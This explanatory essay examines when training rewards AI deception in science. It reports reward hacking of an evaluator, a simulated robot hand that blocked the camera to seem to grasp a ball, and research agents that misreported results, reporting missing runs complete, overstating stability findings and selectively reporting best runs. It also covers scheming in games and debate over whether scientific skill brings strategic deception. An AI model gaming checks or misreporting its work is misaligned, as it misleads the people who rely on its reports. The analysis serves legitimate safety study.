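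To see how this can go wrong, suppose a problem asks for a function that is never negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = −sin²(10πx)

equals zero at all eleven points and is negative everywhere between them. It passes the test while breaking the rule almost everywhere.

An evaluator of this kind has no beliefs, so exploiting it deceives nobody until a mathematician trusts the score. The search favors whatever passes the test, regardless of whether the mathematician trusts it, but a person who relies on the test can end up with a false belief. In the project described in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), the most time-consuming work was adjusting the scoring and other design choices until they matched the intended mathematics. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that people have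 to design an "unhackable evaluator" by hand for such systems.

### The robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball

An AI system trained on a physical or scientific task has someone to mislead once a person's judgment determines its reward. In the best-known example, from 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. They showed people pairs of attempts and rewarded the robot for the ones people preferred, instead of measuring whether the hand held the ball.

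The reviewers watched from a single camera angle. Park and colleagues recount that the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it seemed to have grasped the ball. The reviewers' approval reinforced the trick.

Grasping a ball involves no opponent, and nothing suggests that the robot represented what the reviewers believed. Its behavior still fits Park's definition of deception, because the robot regularly gave the reviewers a false belief and was rewarded as a result. A sensor on the ball would have removed the incentive to deceive without changing the task, the robot or the learning method.

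The same could happen to a program that predicts protein structures. If biologists rated its predictions by eye and training rewarded high ratings, a tidy but made-up structure might score higher than a messy but accurate one. Training would then reward the program for misleading people, even though the way proteins fold would not have changed.

The table compares five systems by how they learned and what determined their reward or loss in training.

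| System | Learning method | What training compared or rewarded | Could misleading output pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Supervised | Match to measured structures | No |
| Cicero's language model | Supervised | Match to human messages | Yes, where the human message was misleading |
| AlphaProof | Reinforcement | Proofs that Lean accepts | No |
| DeepNash | Reinforcement | Wins against an opponent | Yes |
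| Robot hand | Reinforcement | Approval from people watching one camera | Yes |

Each learning method appears both in systems that learned to deceive and in systems that did not, so the method can't be the whole explanation. The source of the reward fits the cases better, but the five systems differ too much to amount to a controlled experiment.

### Research agents that misreport their results

Language-model agents now run experiments and write up the results, often for readers who never look at the underlying files. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, mostly from US national laboratories. The scientists behind the original papers chose the research directions and set the standards. Of the 135 resulting papers, 114 failed an integrity check, including 85 that reported numbers contradicting the evidence and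 68 that claimed work the agent had not completed.

One agent, Claude Fable 5, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings. The program it wrote to launch the experiments included only one setting. It then wrote a second program to check that everything had run, but took the list of experiments from the launcher instead of the original plan. The checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started.

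This looks more like carelessness than deceit, because the agent first misled itself and then kept relying on its checker in later reviews. Lee and colleagues found similarly lenient checking in 58 of the 64 work records they examined by hand.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, looked more closely at the same papers and labeled 256 numerical claims. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measurement or run. Signs of overt cheating, such as typing in a result instead of calculating it, were rare. The overall failure rate also depends on which language model judges the papers. The judge was GPT-6 Astra, and when Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different model grade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many.

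A second case is harder to excuse. *RIDAR* (2026) describes an agent that combined several image-recognition models to identify plant diseases. To test whether its choice of models was stable, the agent repeated the selection on 40 random resamples of the data. It chose one model in 95% of the resamples, another in 62.5% and a third in 55%. It then added a fourth model that it never tested this way. Its final report stated that the selected core had appeared in more than 90% of the resamples, which was true only of the first model.

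The false statement made the work look better than it was, but one flattering error doesn't prove a pattern. Honest mistakes should sometimes make an agent's results look worse, so counting errors in both directions would help. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) gives a partial count from agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model. Only 16% of the results that agents read as improvements beat the best result so far, compared with 1% of those they read as no improvement. The agents were clearly too optimistic, but they also wasted effort by basing later experiments on 91% of the supposed improvements, which an agent that was only trying to fool a reader would have no reason to do.

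A 2026 case study called InnovationEval, summarized by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, provides better evidence of awareness. Its agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset, but mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Their working notes showed they were aware of this practice.

*Inference after coding agents* (2026) found that selective reporting varied with the model and the situation. Claude explicitly refused to pick the most compelling finding from a set of analyses, and two AI reviewers judged up to 99.5% of some agents' analyses methodologically sound.

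These studies show that agents can make false reports even when the subject is scientific. None of the studies trained an agent on its readers' approval and measured the effect, so they can't show that such approval caused the misreporting.

### A proof and a manuscript

A computer can check a proof written in Lean, so people don't have to verify it line by line. They only have to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant and that the proof uses no illegitimate assumptions.

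Proofs in ordinary language depend much more on their readers to catch mistakes. When AlphaEvolve worked on Kakeya sets, sets of points containing a line in every direction, Google's reasoning system Deep Think wrote proofs about the sets it found. In three dimensions, Georgiev and colleagues could compare Deep Think's formulas with the actual sizes of the sets, and AlphaProof could translate a proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proofs were too difficult for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare, so the mathematicians had to check the work by hand and could have missed a persuasive mistake that Lean would have caught.

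A simple calculation shows why this matters for training. Suppose an agent's experiment has failed. It earns h for admitting this, or 1 for a false claim of success that the reviewer accepts. If the reviewer catches false claims with probability d and charges a penalty F for each, a false claim earns on average

(1 − d) − dF.

A perfect checker catches every false claim (d = 1), so a false claim never earns anything. But suppose a reviewer catches 60% of false claims, charges no penalty and gives 0.1 for an honest failure. A false claim then earns 0.4 on average, four times as much as an honest failure. The reviewer could remove the incentive to make false claims by charging a penalty above 0.5, catching more than 90% of false claims, or giving more than 0.4 for an honest failure.

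According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), audits have found that automated reviewers overrate papers written by language models and penalize critical statements or warnings about risks. An agent trained on these reviewers' scores could learn to leave out its caveats.

Better checkers would help, but many scientific questions have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. A scientist proposing a new theory may wait years for a decisive experiment.

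### Choosing cooperative tasks

Park and colleagues conclude that developers should choose training tasks more carefully and consider whether a task favors "anti-social versus pro-social behavior". Meta used Diplomacy to study cooperation with people, but Park and colleagues think a collaborative game would have served the same purpose without rewarding betrayal. They also want ethics boards to review such choices, because methods developed for one game can spread to other products.

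The best argument for this advice is that it removes the incentive to deceive. Meta tried to make Cicero honest with filters and carefully labeled data, but some false messages still got through. In a cooperative game such as Hanabi, players usually have nothing to gain from false messages. There is also limited evidence that habits from games carry over to other tasks, which gives developers another reason for caution.

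However, a cooperative task can reward deception if people grade the result, as happened with the robot hand. Cooperative games also leave out much of what makes Diplomacy useful for research. People who negotiate over prices or treaties have partly conflicting interests, and a program that has only had trustworthy partners may handle a dishonest one badly. The advice to choose a better game is good for a laboratory that studies games, but it is less useful to a company whose general-purpose model has to bargain, sell and write reports.

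### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to act, and goals. Their design keeps the intelligence, limits the system's actions to giving probabilities, and is meant to prevent goals from forming. They contrast a chess program, which prefers winning to losing, with a classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities, which has no preferred answer.

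Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop this into a more formal argument. The predictor would train on a fixed dataset and would never be rewarded for the effects of its predictions on the world. The dataset would present most human writing as a record of what somebody said. Cicero's message about its girlfriend, for example, would become "a player wrote that he was on the phone with his girlfriend", and the predictor would separately estimate whether the claim was true. It could then learn how people lie without learning to imitate them.

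This extends an advantage of AlphaFold's training to questions about almost anything. Bengio and colleagues argue that causing serious harm would take many coordinated false predictions, which random errors would rarely produce and training would never encourage. They prove, under certain assumptions, that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error, before training favors some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

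Those numbers are invented. The researchers give reasons to expect both real numbers to be small, but they have not measured them for a working system. They also specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but they do not provide a finished method for it. AlphaFold had measured answers to train on, while a Scientist AI would have to infer many of its answers from what people say.

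Another objection is that people could easily turn an honest predictor into an agent. If someone asked it how a winning poker player would bet, an accurate answer would include bluffs, and a simple program could then place those bets. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this risk in both papers. In 2025, they proposed having another copy of the predictor estimate the harm from each answer and block any answer whose estimated harm exceeds a set threshold. That might stop a plan for a cyberattack, but relying on such a filter means that safety depends on how people use the predictor as well as how they train it.

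### Whether hard science brings strategic skill with it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects powerful AI to be extremely difficult to align with human interests, doubts that choosing a harmless subject would be enough. He argues that proving theorems, doing engineering and manipulating people draw on many of the same deep patterns of problem-solving. Just as a system that learns to drive red cars well can also drive blue ones without being trained on them, a system able to do very hard scientific work might also be able to work out how to mislead its overseers.

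*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, which does not speak for Yudkowsky, puts a similar view more bluntly: "Can't have a genius engineer who isn't also a genius schemer". It treats general intelligence as something a system either has or lacks. On this view, AlphaFold lacks it and so is not a counterexample. This makes the view hard to test, because any safe scientific program could also be said to lack general intelligence.

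Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied to Yudkowsky that evolution shaped human brains very little for science and much more for the skills people use to gain power, so an AI trained mainly on science could become far better at science than at gaining power. Yudkowsky partly agreed, but thought that people who don't see what the two abilities have in common will overestimate the gap between them. He also conceded in 2021 that a system might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by combining a huge number of fairly shallow patterns.

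Results from 2026 partly support each side. Claude agents ran experiments and wrote them up as papers for Lee and colleagues, although none of the papers met the scientists' standards. A Claude model also schemed successfully as an evil player in Blood on the Clocktower. The same family of models can therefore have some scientific and strategic ability. But those models learned from text on nearly every subject, including strategy and lying, so these results don't show that science alone would have taught them to scheme.

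Even if the two abilities develop together, a system that can deceive won't necessarily do so. The most successful saboteur in LieCraft, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely chose that role. Choosing tasks and rewards carefully could still affect how often a capable system deceives people, although a low rate would offer little reassurance if the system deceived them when the stakes were highest.

Researchers could test the effect of grading by training two copies of one general-purpose model on the same research problems, with the same method and amount of computing. Hidden measurements or a proof checker would determine one copy's reward, and readers who saw only the write-up would determine the other's. If the grading leads to deception, the second copy should misreport its results more often. If hard scientific work itself leads to strategic deception, both copies should begin to mislead people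 as they improve, including in later tasks where a person judges the outcome.
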